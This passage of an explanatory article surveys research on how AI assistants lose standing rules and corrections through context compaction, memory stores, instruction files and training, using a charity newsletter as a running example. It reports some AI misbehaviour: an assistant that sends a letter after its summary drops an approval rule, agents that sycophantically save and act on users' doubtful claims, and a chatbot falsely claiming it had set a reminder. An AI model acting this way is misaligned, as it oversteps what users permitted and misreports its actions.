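| What counted as kept | A clear instruction | A statement or a clear implication |

Joining sessions together makes the planted rule look less relevant. The average chat history contained 128 separate conversations, and a model that reads one request for metric units followed by 127 other topics might reasonably assume the request no longer applies. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in the research histories but 6.7% in the chats.

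The choice of model probably matters as much. The open models lost most of the 126 constraints from software issues, even though these were natural and came from unstitched sessions. Results also depended on the summarising model in Chen's experiments, where GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The gap is also smaller when similar kinds of rule are compared. In real coding sessions, about 64% of process instructions and 63% of exclusions survived, so 81% is too high for a rule like Amina's. Her session is about one letter and her rule is relevant to it, so 17% is probably too low. No study has varied these factors one at a time or measured sessions like hers, so a more exact estimate would be guesswork.

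### Why rules go first

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what is needed to continue the task, such as which files it has changed and what comes next. The summary may omit a prohibition because the model can continue without it, though not necessarily correctly.

A second reason may be that obeying an instruction not to do something leaves no trace in the work. A feature the user asked for shows up in the finished code, the list of completed steps or the plan, so a progress report will probably mention it. When the assistant obeys an instruction not to send an email, there is no completed step to report. This explanation is an inference from the results, and neither study tested it.

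Suppose Amina's session has grown long because she attached twelve old newsletters, a budget and a folder of photos. The application might replace it with this:

> The user is preparing the charity's October letter to members. The fourth draft is done, with a shorter paragraph about the roof and the greeting changed to "Dear members". The next steps are to correct the date of the annual meeting, choose a photo and send the letter from the charity's account.

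Everything in this summary is true. Her correction is still there because it is part of the draft. The exception for the foundation is gone because this letter isn't addressed to the foundation. The approval rule is gone too, and sending is now the last item on a to-do list. If Amina comes back from lunch and types "carry on", the assistant may correct the date, pick a photo and send the letter, which would be the right thing to do based on the summary alone.

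### When a summary helps

Besides letting a session continue, compaction lowers the cost of generating each token, which rises with the length of the context. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that this cost was 3.6 to 7 times as high with a context of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. The paper also reports that frequent compaction reduced strong models' accuracy little or not at all across a wide range of long tasks. However, these are mostly measures of task success, which can stay the same even when compaction drops rules.

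Compaction can also raise success rates. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) tested their company's product on 100 coding tasks, using a model with 27 billion parameters and a context window of about 49,000 tokens. In long sessions, compaction raised the share of solved tasks from 41% to 53%. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 23 percentage points. Some sessions ended because the model used up the rest of its window while reasoning about a single step. This happened in 102 of 200 sessions without compaction and 85 with it.

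Each summary took a median of 161 seconds, and the gain disappeared under a 45-minute limit. The gain also depended on compaction starting early. In a smaller follow-up with a threshold of 48,000 tokens, compaction ran in only 4 of 50 sessions, because most of the others ended before reaching the threshold. The results therefore apply mainly to small context windows.

In CONPACT, the model followed rules most often when the rule was added after a summary. With the full history and the rule in the first message, it chose the compliant answer in 59% to 71% of cases, not far above the 46% to 51% without any rule. With the rule added after a summary, it did so in 94% to 100%. Some of this improvement comes from putting the rule right before the question, but an application can still follow rules better after compaction than before if it keeps them separate from the summary.

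Training may improve the summaries themselves. Jiang and colleagues penalised a small model when its behaviour after a summary differed from what it would have done with the full history. They measured the difference as

D(π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history))

where π gives the probability of each possible next token and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The model solved 4.6 percentage points more search tasks and 4.3 points more coding tasks than one trained only on task success. In principle, the penalty should also discourage a summary that drops an approval rule, because the model would then be more likely to send the letter. The tests didn't check this.

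### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is pinning, or storing the rule outside the history that the application summarises and adding it again after every compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations from 30% to zero and took about 47 tokens. A rule in the system message needed no further protection, because the application didn't summarise that message. Pinning works only if someone has identified the rule, and a user who mentions it in passing won't usually mark it as a rule.

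Wang and colleagues' extractor is a small model that checks each new user message for an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. When it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the application attaches to every summary. The extractor kept 90% to 95% of the planted rules, and models then chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of cases. The extractor took at most 13 seconds to read a 100,000-token history.

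This result probably overstates how well the extractor works. By default, the planted rules began with "For the rest of this session", the wording the extractor searches for. The retention figures also don't show how many passing remarks it mistakenly recorded as rules. The published design adds rules and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing a rule the user has withdrawn.

It should easily recognise Amina's approval rule. It would probably record the foundation exception too, because it also sees the question she was answering when she said "Yes, except...". But it is instructed to ignore one-off corrections, and "members, not donors" looks like one.

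Asking the summarising model to keep every rule is simpler than using the extractor, but it keeps fewer rules. Adding that instruction to the Anthropic prompt raised the share of rules kept in the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The extractor kept 90.3% of the rules in the same histories.

Summarising earlier loses fewer rules per summary because the history is shorter, but it also means more summaries. In the table above, a rule in the first message had a 36% chance of surviving one summary at 100,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 50,000. If the application summarises twice at the shorter length and the chances are the same each time, the rule survives both with probability 0.59² = 35%, about the same as for one summary at 100,000. The second summary might do better, since the first has already stated the rule briefly, but Wang and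 colleagues measured only single compactions. Frequent summaries also take time. In tests by Cim and colleagues, compaction took 51% to 62% of total running time at a threshold of 16,000 tokens, and 9% to 15% at 96,000.

Saving the full history to a file means nothing is permanently lost. Salle and colleagues included the file's location in the summary, but task scores did not clearly improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the file helped agents follow the rules. A file is most useful when the agent knows what it is missing, such as the exact date of the annual meeting, but an assistant that has lost Amina's approval rule has no reason to look for it.

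| Remedy | Who has to act | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | The application, once someone has identified the rule | Approval rules and prohibitions |
| A separate extractor | The application | Rules that users mention in passing |
| A better summarising prompt | The application | A cheap addition to the other remedies |
| Restating the rule | The user | Just before a risky step |
| Summarising earlier | The application | Small windows, when time allows |
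| Saving the history to a file | The application, and then the agent, which must look | Facts the agent knows it needs |

Amina can't choose most of these herself. If her application has a settings field for instructions that it sends with every call, she should put the approval rule there. Otherwise she can restate the rule whenever she returns to a long session, instead of typing only "carry on". In the inbox experiment, a reminder prevented more than half of the violations but not all, so an email program that won't act until she clicks to approve is still safer.

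## Carrying context into the next session

In November, Amina opens a new session and types, "Time for this month's letter, same as last time." Her approval rule, the word "members" and the exception for the foundation are all in October's session, and they can affect the November letter only if something carries them over.

### What people expect an assistant to remember

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for mistaken expectations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot was free and had no user accounts or access to earlier conversations. In the expanded version of the study, language models screened 11,429 conversations about Python, and the researchers reviewed those the models flagged. The researchers found 450 in which the user seemed to expect something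 the chatbot couldn't do. In 221 of these, the user expected it to read web pages. Only eight of the 450 referred to an earlier session.

One of those eight users began, "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", and later objected, "no, i gave you the script already". Another said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The assistant asked whether they would like to continue, although it had nothing to continue from. Five people instead tried to erase the session, usually by typing "clear", and the assistant never told them that no such command existed.

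Eight is probably an undercount, because the researchers could label only what users wrote, and they left out people who pasted in the relevant parts of an old conversation, since those people seemed to know the chatbot needed them. Expecting a chatbot to remember earlier sessions is also harder to call a mistake now that several assistants do. Whether a user is right depends on the product and on whether she has turned the memory setting off. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about expecting ChatGPT to run code, which it could at first do only for some subscribers.

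### Four ways to carry context over

| Method | Who writes the text | When the model receives it | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | The assistant, usually when the user asks it to remember something | At the start of a session, or when a note seems relevant | Anything nobody asked it to save |
| A background profile | A separate process that reads old conversations | As for saved notes | Original wording, and details that seemed minor |
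| Search over old chats | Nobody, because the transcripts already exist | When the application or the model runs a search | Whatever the search doesn't find |
| An instruction file or handover note | The user, a developer or the assistant | At the start of every session, or only the next one for a handover note | Whatever the writer left out |

The first two differ mainly in whether the user or a model selects what to keep. With saved notes, Amina can say "remember that we have members, not donors" and expect to find roughly that sentence in her settings. A background profile doesn't require her to remember to ask, but a model has to judge, after she has left, whether her correction was a lasting wish or applied only to one letter.

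Search keeps the exact words but has to find them. A common method turns the new message and each stored text into lists of numbers, q and m, which represent their meaning. The program then compares them by cosine similarity,

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

and returns the k stored texts with the highest values. Say the foundation that paid for the roof is called the Hartley Trust. If Amina asks for "a letter to the foundation that paid for the roof", the search will probably find her exception. If she asks for "a letter to the Hartley Trust", it may return other letters that mention the trust and miss the exchange in which she explained why it is different.

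An instruction file avoids the search because the application loads the whole file every time. Coding agents rely heavily on these files, which are called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and kept in the project folder. A handover note covers one piece of unfinished work, such as a letter that still needs a date. The assistant can write it at the end of a session, while it still has the conversation, and the user can correct it before closing the window.

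### How the main products do it

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, in April 2024, was a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to it only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". "Members, not donors" contains no such cue, so this version would probably not have saved it.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which writes memories from many past conversations without the user asking. It supplemented the list of saved memories, but OpenAI says it was never good enough to work on its own. The version released in June 2026 is meant to work without the list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the new version's output as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read a summary of the memories,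 add to it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when.

Amina sees a summary of the memory, not the memory itself. A line such as "Writes a monthly letter to charity members" might summarize a fuller entry that includes the foundation, or it might be everything that was stored, and she can't tell which from the page. The website Glasp contrasts this with a process, also called dreaming, that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 for Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers. On a schedule, that process reviews past sessions, merges duplicates, removes outdated entries and writes the result to plain-text notes that people can open.

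The Claude and Gemini chat apps also gained memory of earlier chats in 2025. Developers who build on these models have to set up more of this memory themselves, and as described earlier, Google's stored histories leave out the system instruction.

### OpenAI's three tests

OpenAI evaluates memory on three abilities. The scores below come from press reports of its results.

| Test | An example from OpenAI | Reported scores |
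|---|---|---|
| Carrying facts forward | Recommending a flash that fits the user's underwater camera, without asking which camera it is | 41.5% (2024), 67.9% (2025), 82.8% (2026) |
| Following preferences and constraints | Suggesting vegetarian meals to someone who once said they were vegetarian | 31.4% in an earlier version, 71.3% (2026) |
| Staying current | Recommending takeaway near home after a trip to Singapore has ended | 9.4% (2024), 52.2% (2025), 75.1% (2026) |

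The Decoder gives all of these figures except the 9.4%. NDTV's *ChatGPT Is 'Dreaming' To Cure Its Digital Amnesia* also reports 41.5% and nearly 83% for facts. The 9.4% comes from a weaker source, AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*. That figure would explain why The Decoder says staying current improved most, since the rise from 52.2% to 75.1% is smaller than the gain on preferences, but this is only indirect support.

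OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. It published sample questions but didn't report how many it used in total, or whether ChatGPT ran on the same model for all three versions. If a newer model answered the 2026 questions, some of the gain may come from the model rather than its memory. An improvement is believable because the 2024 version saved so little. The exact percentages are less informative to an outsider, especially about someone whose needs don't resemble the sample questions.

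The second row matters most for Amina because her approval rule is a constraint. Even the newest version failed to follow almost three in ten of the preferences and constraints in OpenAI's test. That failure rate may be tolerable for restaurant suggestions, but not for permission to email the whole membership.

### Where a fact gets lost

A single score doesn't show why the assistant failed. The application may never have saved the fact, may have changed it while summarising, or may have stored it correctly but not retrieved it. Or the model may have received the fact and not used it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that separate these four failures.

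| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The fact never enters the store | The system rejects "Dan likes burgers" because it already has "Dan likes pizza" |
| Summarising | A detail that matters disappears | "Deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts" |
| Retrieving | The store has the fact, but the search doesn't return it | Answering a question takes three linked facts, and the search finds one |
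| Using | The model has the fact but doesn't apply it | Marek gives a coin only to friends of at least seven years, and the model says a friend of eight years will "probably" get one |

In each test, the memory system receives short invented passages in separate conversations, and GPT-5 mini then answers questions about them in new ones. GPT-5 mini also grades the answers. As grader, it has access to everything the system stored and retrieved, so it checks the stages in order and assigns the failure to the first one that went wrong. On 100 examples that people also graded, it classified the errors correctly 98.4% of the time.

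The stages are harder to separate than that figure suggests. Garg and colleagues count the Marek example as a failure to use the memory, but in the stored text he was "usually" ready to give the coin after seven years. "Probably" is a fair reading of "usually", so the error may have come from the summary.

Garg and colleagues tested four open-source memory systems (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem). Facts with conditions were especially fragile. In the harder version of the test for such facts, the passage puts the habit in one sentence, the condition in another and the link between them in a third, with other material in between. All four systems compressed these passages too much and lost or altered the details that decided the answer. The meaning of Amina's exception is similarly spread across her edit, the assistant's question about future letters and her reply, "Yes, except...".

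In another test, the system had to answer a question using several compatible stored preferences, such as three kinds of hat for different weather. Most of the failures were in retrieval. Amina's preferences for "members" and "donors" are also compatible, because each word is correct for different readers. A system that retrieves only "members" will use the wrong word when writing to the foundation, and one that treats the two preferences as contradictory may delete one of them.

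Retrieving more memories for each question improved results when the system had stored the relevant detail but failed to retrieve it, and did little when the summary had already lost that detail. Using a stronger model in the memory system didn't raise accuracy on most tasks and sometimes lowered it, partly because stronger models wrote longer memories that cluttered the context.

Keeping the original text didn't fully solve the problem either. Garg and colleagues included a baseline that stored every conversation word for word and searched it by cosine similarity. It made no summaries that could lose details, and it did best on facts with conditions. It did worst when the answer depended on several facts from different conversations, because nothing had connected them. This supports using search for exact wording and a written note for anything that has to be combined from several conversations.

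No system did best on every test. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of linked items, did well on most of them but failed badly at finding compatible preferences. Mem0 was good at finding compatible preferences but missed details in long descriptions. All the passages were invented, short and designed to be difficult, and none of the systems was ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the results are better evidence of how memory fails than of how often it fails in the products most people use.

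### How small losses add up

Moderate losses at each stage add up to a large one. Take 100 facts that a user would want the assistant to have next month, and suppose that the application writes down 90% of them, keeps 85% of those accurately and retrieves 80% of the accurate ones when they matter (all invented figures):

100 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 61.2

About 61 of the 100 facts reach the model. Of the other 39, the application never saved 10, distorted 13 or 14 and failed to retrieve about 15. If the model then uses 95% of what it receives, about 58 have any effect.

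Perfect writing would raise the 61 to 68, perfect summaries would raise it to 72, and perfect retrieval would raise it to between 76 and 77. Perfecting the stage with the lowest success rate would help most, but a user who sees only the final letter can't tell which stage that is. If the four stages were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 95% of the time to reach a score of 82.8% like OpenAI's.

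Averages don't show that some kinds of information are retained much less reliably than others, such as the prohibitions that summaries tend to drop within a session. They also don't show that a distorted fact can do more harm than a missing one. If the memory contains "Always write 'members'" without the exception for the Hartley Trust, the assistant will write "Dear members" to the trust. With no memory at all, it would have used "donors", which is right for this one reader.

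### What memory gains over 20 sessions

Recalling facts is only useful if it improves later sessions. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how an assistant should work, such as putting the main points at the end. Each user had 20 sessions on each of five sets of problems in maths, logic, medicine and general knowledge, with a new problem in each session. If a reply violated a preference, the user said so and used nothing from it.

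After each session, the assistant wrote down what it had learned about the user's preferences and updated its notes. At the start of the next one, it received all the notes in its system prompt, and a model also picked out the relevant parts at each turn. Four open models performed as follows, averaged over all the sessions:

| Model | Success without memory | Success with memory | Corrections per session without memory | Corrections per session with memory |
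|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | 2.98 | 1.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 2.67 | 2.62 |

With memory, the largest model needed about a third fewer corrections. Most of the improvement came in the first five sessions. Qwen improved least on corrections, and its success rate fell slightly. After Mehri and colleagues trained Qwen to write better notes about each session, its success rate rose to 39.6%, so its earlier notes seem to have been the problem.

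The content of the notes also mattered. Llama-3.3-70B reached 43.3% with Mem0 and 46.4% with the researchers' own design. Mem0 tended to store facts from past problems, which didn't help with the next one, while the researchers' design stored how the user liked to work. Amina's assistant could make the same mistake by storing October's news but not her preference for approving drafts.

The simulation favours memory in some respects. Its users objected to every violation and their preferences never changed, whereas real people often fix a draft without comment. The simulated users also refused to learn anything from a badly presented answer, which tied success closely to preferences. However, the averages understate the benefit of memory because they include the first session, when the notes were still empty. The models are also old, and stronger ones may write and use notes better.

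In a smaller test, 19 people followed a set of preferences through three sessions, with and without assistant memory. By the third session, the median conversation about coding took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. For people who switched between writing, maths and coding, the median was 4 turns with memory and 8 without. Participants still found that the assistant carried preferences less well from one kind of work to another, and that a preference it had learned worked less well than one they restated. Amina therefore has another reason to restate her approval rule before a letter goes out, even if the assistant has saved it.

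### Whether instruction files help

Most of the evidence on instruction files comes from programming. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen (2026) tested coding agents with model-generated files and with files that developers had written for their own projects. In general, neither kind raised the share of tasks the agents completed, and the files increased costs by more than 20% on average.

Later descriptions have made this result sound worse. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) reports that the files "generally reduced task success rates", but Gloaguen's own summary says only that the files didn't generally improve those rates. The later paper attributes the extra cost to agents following the files closely, which led them to explore more of the project and run more tests.

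*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on whether the code was correct, in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 real tasks. Agents that failed had usually chosen the wrong design or connected the parts wrongly, and knowing more about the project wouldn't have prevented that. The project's real AGENTS.md never turned a near miss into a pass. With so few tasks, the study could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. It could have missed a smaller but worthwhile gain, such as one the size of the 8-point drop in the earlier study when requests to coding agents left out the desired behaviour.

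Both studies measured whether agents finished the task, but that isn't the main reason to write down a standing rule. A file that contains "Don't send anything until I reply 'send'" should make the assistant wait, though it won't improve Amina's letter. The evidence on following rules is more encouraging, because Gloaguen found that agents followed the instructions in the files well. General descriptions of the project didn't help. Gloaguen concludes that the files are useful for practices that differ from the usual ones, and a charity calling its supporters members is one such practice.

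The file should therefore be short and contain what the assistant couldn't guess or look up. Amina's might read:

> Don't send any email until I've seen the final version and replied "send". Call the charity's supporters "members", except in letters to the Hartley Trust, which paid for the roof. In those, write "donors". Past letters are in the Letters folder.

This puts the exception next to the rule it limits. It also gives both the foundation's name and what the foundation did, so the assistant doesn't have to connect the two. The charity's history and a definition of a newsletter would only add length.

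A handover note is different because it should go out of date. At the end of a session in which she didn't finish, Amina could ask for one like this:

> The second draft of the November letter is saved in Letters as "Nov-2". I've approved only the paragraph on the new roof. The remaining tasks are to check the date of the carol evening with Tom, then choose a photo. Nothing has been sent.

An assistant is most likely to leave out the distinction between what she has approved and what she hasn't, since a list of completed work can describe both as done. She should delete the note when the letter goes out, or December's session may start with old instructions to check the date of the carol evening.

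### Choosing where to put things

| Kind of information | Where to put it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about what the assistant may do | An instruction file or a settings field that applies to every session, and a lock in the email program if there is one | That the wording says who must approve what |
| A lasting fact or correction | An instruction file or a saved note | That any exception is in the same entry |
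| Taste in tone and length | A background profile, or a letter she likes | That it hasn't turned one month's choice into a habit |
| The state of unfinished work | A handover note | That it separates approved text from drafts |
| Exact wording, names and dates | The original document, with its location in the instruction file | That the assistant can open it |
| Anything that applies only once | Nowhere | That the assistant hasn't saved it anyway |

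Amina can set this up at the end of a session in a few minutes:

1. Ask the assistant to list everything from the session that should still apply next time, and correct the list.
2. Put each item where the table suggests. Write it so that someone who hadn't read the conversation would understand it.
3. Open the memory page or the file and read what is there. The assistant's word isn't enough. In one of the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues read, a chatbot with no access to a calendar said it had set a reminder for a phone call.
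4. Start a new session and make an ordinary request that depends on a detail, such as "Draft a thank-you letter to the Hartley Trust." Asking "Do you remember the exception?" would give the answer away.
5. If the draft says "Dear members", look at the stored text again. If the exception isn't there, add it. If it is there, ask the assistant which instructions it has for letters to the trust. An answer without the exception suggests that the application didn't load it, and she should move it to a place that loads every time. Otherwise, saving it a second time is unlikely to help.

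## Making a correction last

By itself, typing "members, not donors" in October changed only that session's transcript. Where the correction goes determines what else must happen before it affects November's letter.

| Where the correction goes | What must happen before it affects November's letter | How Amina can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| The October conversation | The application searches old chats and finds it, or she pastes it in | She can reread the chat |
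| A memory store | A program saves it with its exception and retrieves it, and older notes don't crowd it out | She can open the memory page, if it shows the full text |
| An instruction file | Someone edits the file, and the application loads it | She can read the file |
| The weights | The company trains on her conversation and releases the new model, and the training changes letters like hers | She can only watch how the model behaves |

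An instruction file is the easiest of these to correct, because Amina can replace the old line and see that it is gone. A memory store is harder because programs keep adding notes to it, and some of those notes may repeat the old claim in other words.

### When old notes bury the correction

Suppose the assistant saved "Writes to the charity's donors every month" in September. In later sessions it retrieved that note and wrote others based on it, such as "Donors like a warm opening" and "The donor letter goes out in the first week". Amina's correction adds one accurate note to a store that contains several wrong ones. A search for "monthly letter" may return all the wrong notes, which look like separate pieces of evidence although they come from a single mistake.

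Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, call this "memory echo", meaning the extra exposure that an old claim gains when a system keeps reprocessing it without any new evidence. They tested four memory systems on 190 questions. For each question, they planted an old answer and gave it one of three histories:

- The system stored the answer once.
- The system stored it and retrieved it six times, writing nothing new.
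- The system stored it and retrieved it six times, saving a reworded copy each time.

They then added the same verified correction to every history, ran 30 searches that changed nothing in the store, and asked the question. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 98.4% of questions correctly after either of the first two histories, so reading the old claim repeatedly did no harm. When the system had saved new copies of the old claim, the model answered only 64.2% to 68.4% correctly, depending on the memory system, and gave the old answer to about one question in five.

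To measure how much of a list of search results the old claim occupies, the researchers used

echo density = Σ wᵣbᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ, with wᵣ = 1/log₂(r + 1)

Here r is a result's position in the list, bᵣ is 1 if the result descends from the old claim and 0 if it doesn't, and sᵣ is how close the result is in meaning to the original claim. The weight w makes higher positions count for more. Suppose a search returns five notes, with Amina's correction first and four near-identical copies of the old claim below it. The weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, so the density is 1.95/2.95, or 0.66. A correction can therefore rank first while copies of the old claim still carry most of the weight.

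In the experiment, density after the correction averaged 0.70 to 0.72 when the system had saved copies. Thirty searches later it was still between 0.65 and 0.67. If this carries over to everyday assistants, Amina can't expect the old notes to fade just because she keeps using the correct word.

The proposed remedy requires each note to record which original claim it came from. The application then adds at most one note per original claim to the context, leaves out notes that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to rely on verified facts. The old notes stay in storage. This raised average accuracy across histories with and without saved copies from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6.

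Filtering out the old notes wasn't enough. With only the first two steps, DeepSeek's accuracy was 63.7%, lower than with no remedy. Adding the verified fact raised it to 91.2%. In another test, where the correction was missing or unreliable, the full method lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. Amina should therefore add the right fact to the store as well as remove the wrong ones.

The benchmark supplied labels linking each note to its source, which an ordinary memory store may not have. Part of the improvement came from a final step that could copy the verified text straight into the answer. Because the researchers planted the old answers, the experiment can't show how often echoes form in everyday use.

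### An error that returns

Some systems keep a single summary and rewrite it after each step. This leaves no separate copies of a wrong claim to outnumber a correction, but the claim can still pass from one version to the next. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two such claims through a simulated task. According to the agent's summary, the agent was in a bathroom with a metal pot that contained an unknown substance. The simulation then reported that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty.

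The next summary named the right room but still mentioned the unknown substance. A later summary got the room wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen. The claim about the pot remained despite repeated reports that the pot was empty, then became vague, and finally disappeared without being corrected.

Choi and colleagues selected this single run afterwards, and the agents in their study used small models. The run shows that such relapses can happen but not how common they are. Some of the training methods they compared raised task scores, but they didn't test whether the training made false claims less persistent. For Amina, this means a summary can be right after one update and wrong after a later one, much as "donors" can return when an assistant redrafts a letter.

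### Taking a claim back or editing the note

A user may also need to remove a note that the assistant should never have saved. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied what they call persistent sycophancy, in which an assistant accepts a user's doubtful claim, saves it and relies on it in later sessions. In one of their tasks, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends "Sentimental Archiving" instead. The assistant records this as the user's preference. When the user asks in a new session for a decluttering guide for clients, the assistant advises cataloguing every item.

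The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,600 tasks with sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Each task had a first session containing the claim and a second with three neutral questions, and only the assistant's notes carried over from the first session to the second. The failure rate was the average of four measures of whether any of the three answers relied on the claim. It was 68.1% when the assistant had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't.

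When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, those in which the model saved the claim failed 28.4 percentage points more often. Comparing runs of the same task helps rule out the possibility that models save the claim mostly in tasks where they might have sided with the user anyway. The latest models from four companies failed less often overall, but they also failed more with a saved claim (40.8% of the time) than without one (16.8%).

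The researchers then tested ways to undo the damage, using MiniMax-M3 and two turns of correction between the sessions. These are the failure rates when the second session stayed on the same subject:

| Correction between the sessions | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asked the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
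| The agent was to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking the model to change the note worked better than retracting the claim. The differences look small partly because this model saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of the runs, so there was often no note to fix. Treating every note as unverified had the lowest failure rate, but it would also make Amina's assistant doubt her approval rule, which she wouldn't want.

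Even after two turns of asking the agent to edit its notes, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still there. The agent's answers had improved, but later sessions could still read the old text. Amina should therefore delete wrong entries herself on the memory page where she can. These comparisons all come from one model, so the size of the benefit may differ with other models.

Strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the note later. It reduced failures across all tasks from 35.3% to 29.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% in OpenClaw. A weak warning reduced them much less.

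Results from the same benchmark suggest how to phrase a true correction so that an assistant saves it. In Hermes-Agent, assistants saved 74% of claims that users presented as notes they had written, but 23% of those presented as opinions. OpenClaw saved 77% of repeatable procedures and 7% of opinions. An assistant is therefore more likely to save "Whenever you write our monthly letter, call the readers members" than "I think members sounds nicer".

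Amina still has to read the result. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it omitted the claim's source. For example, "Most of the people on this list are members" could become "Everyone on the list is a member", which would be wrong for the Hartley Trust.

### Keeping the source of a conclusion

Notes are easier to correct if they include the information behind a conclusion. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with problems such as the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. A false statement that the pens came to $27 led the model to a total of $55 instead of the correct $46. Kwon then carried a short note into a new session and told the model there that the pens subtotal was wrong, without giving the right figure.

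A model can redo a sum if its note contains the quantities and prices, but not if the note contains only "the total is $55". When the note included the source, Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right answer in 99% of runs and Grok 4.3 in all of them. Neither ever did when the note contained only the conclusion. Adding irrelevant text to make the second note as long as the first didn't help, so the difference came from what the note contained.

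Keeping the wrong conclusion could also be worse than having no memory. With an empty note, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time. With the old total in the note, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of runs and Grok in 57%. Four of the eight models behaved this way, while the other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both cases.

The models' caution depended on whether they could decline to answer. When Kwon required them to enter a number in a field, as software often does for tool calls, all six models in this test repeated the old wrong total in 49% to 100% of runs. None produced that number when the note was empty. An assistant that must fill in a recipient or a date could likewise repeat an old mistake, even if it would have expressed doubt in conversation.

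*Reclaim Evaluation* also includes a test based on customer-service tasks. Agents with the source in their notes took the corrected action in 76% of runs, compared with 6% for agents with only the earlier conclusion. These notes came from templates, which made the source easy to identify. When a model wrote the note itself from a single general instruction, recovery on the original problems ranged from 49% to 88%, though it reached 100% on arithmetic when Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the note and answered. The source also has to fit in the note. With longer shopping lists, recovery was 88% when the whole list fitted and zero when it didn't.

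Amina's assistant might save "The charity has 412 members" for the annual report. If the treasurer later decides that junior members shouldn't count, the assistant can't work out the new figure from that note. It could if the note also gave the breakdown, 389 adults and 23 juniors.

Giving a reason can also help with her correction about "donors". If she writes "They are members because they pay a subscription and vote at the annual meeting", the assistant can apply those criteria when she asks for a letter to people who bought raffle tickets. With only "write 'members'", it would have to guess. This is an inference from Kwon's results, which cover arithmetic, logic puzzles and bookings but not wording.

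### How a correction reaches the weights

Companies can also use feedback to train a model, but they normally combine many people's feedback first. A company typically collects ratings and conversations that its terms allow it to use, filters them and turns the rest into training examples. A thumbs up or down can label one reply as good or bad. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes two other common methods. One trains the model directly on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and the other trains a second model to score replies as people would.

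Amina's correction could be lost at the filtering stage. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a research collection that keeps only the roughly 3% of conversations in a larger one that show signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for changes. The paper draws about 50,000 examples from 14,000 conversations. If Amina's correction were one of these examples, it would make up 0.002% of the training data.

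Other people's corrections can also conflict with Amina's. Suppose 100 charities send the same request, "Write our monthly letter", and 95 of them write to donors while 5 write to members (invented figures). A model trained to match what these users wanted would learn to write "members" about 5% of the time. That matches the overall split, but Amina, who writes to members, would get the wrong word in 19 letters out of 20. A shared model can tell whose letter it is writing only from its context, so even if her correction reached the weights, her request would still have to identify her charity.

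A correction made by training a new model would also arrive late, because the company has to train, test and release the model, and the application has to switch to it. A line in an instruction file can work in the next session.

### What learning from users has achieved

Research systems can learn directly from what users say after a reply. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* works as follows:

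1. The model writes a reply, and the user responds.
2. The program gives the same model the original request together with the user's response.
3. It compares how likely each token of the old reply is with and without that response.
4. Training makes tokens that have become more likely in hindsight more common, and tokens that have become less likely rarer.

For token yᵢ of a reply to conversation x, with the user's response o, the training signal is

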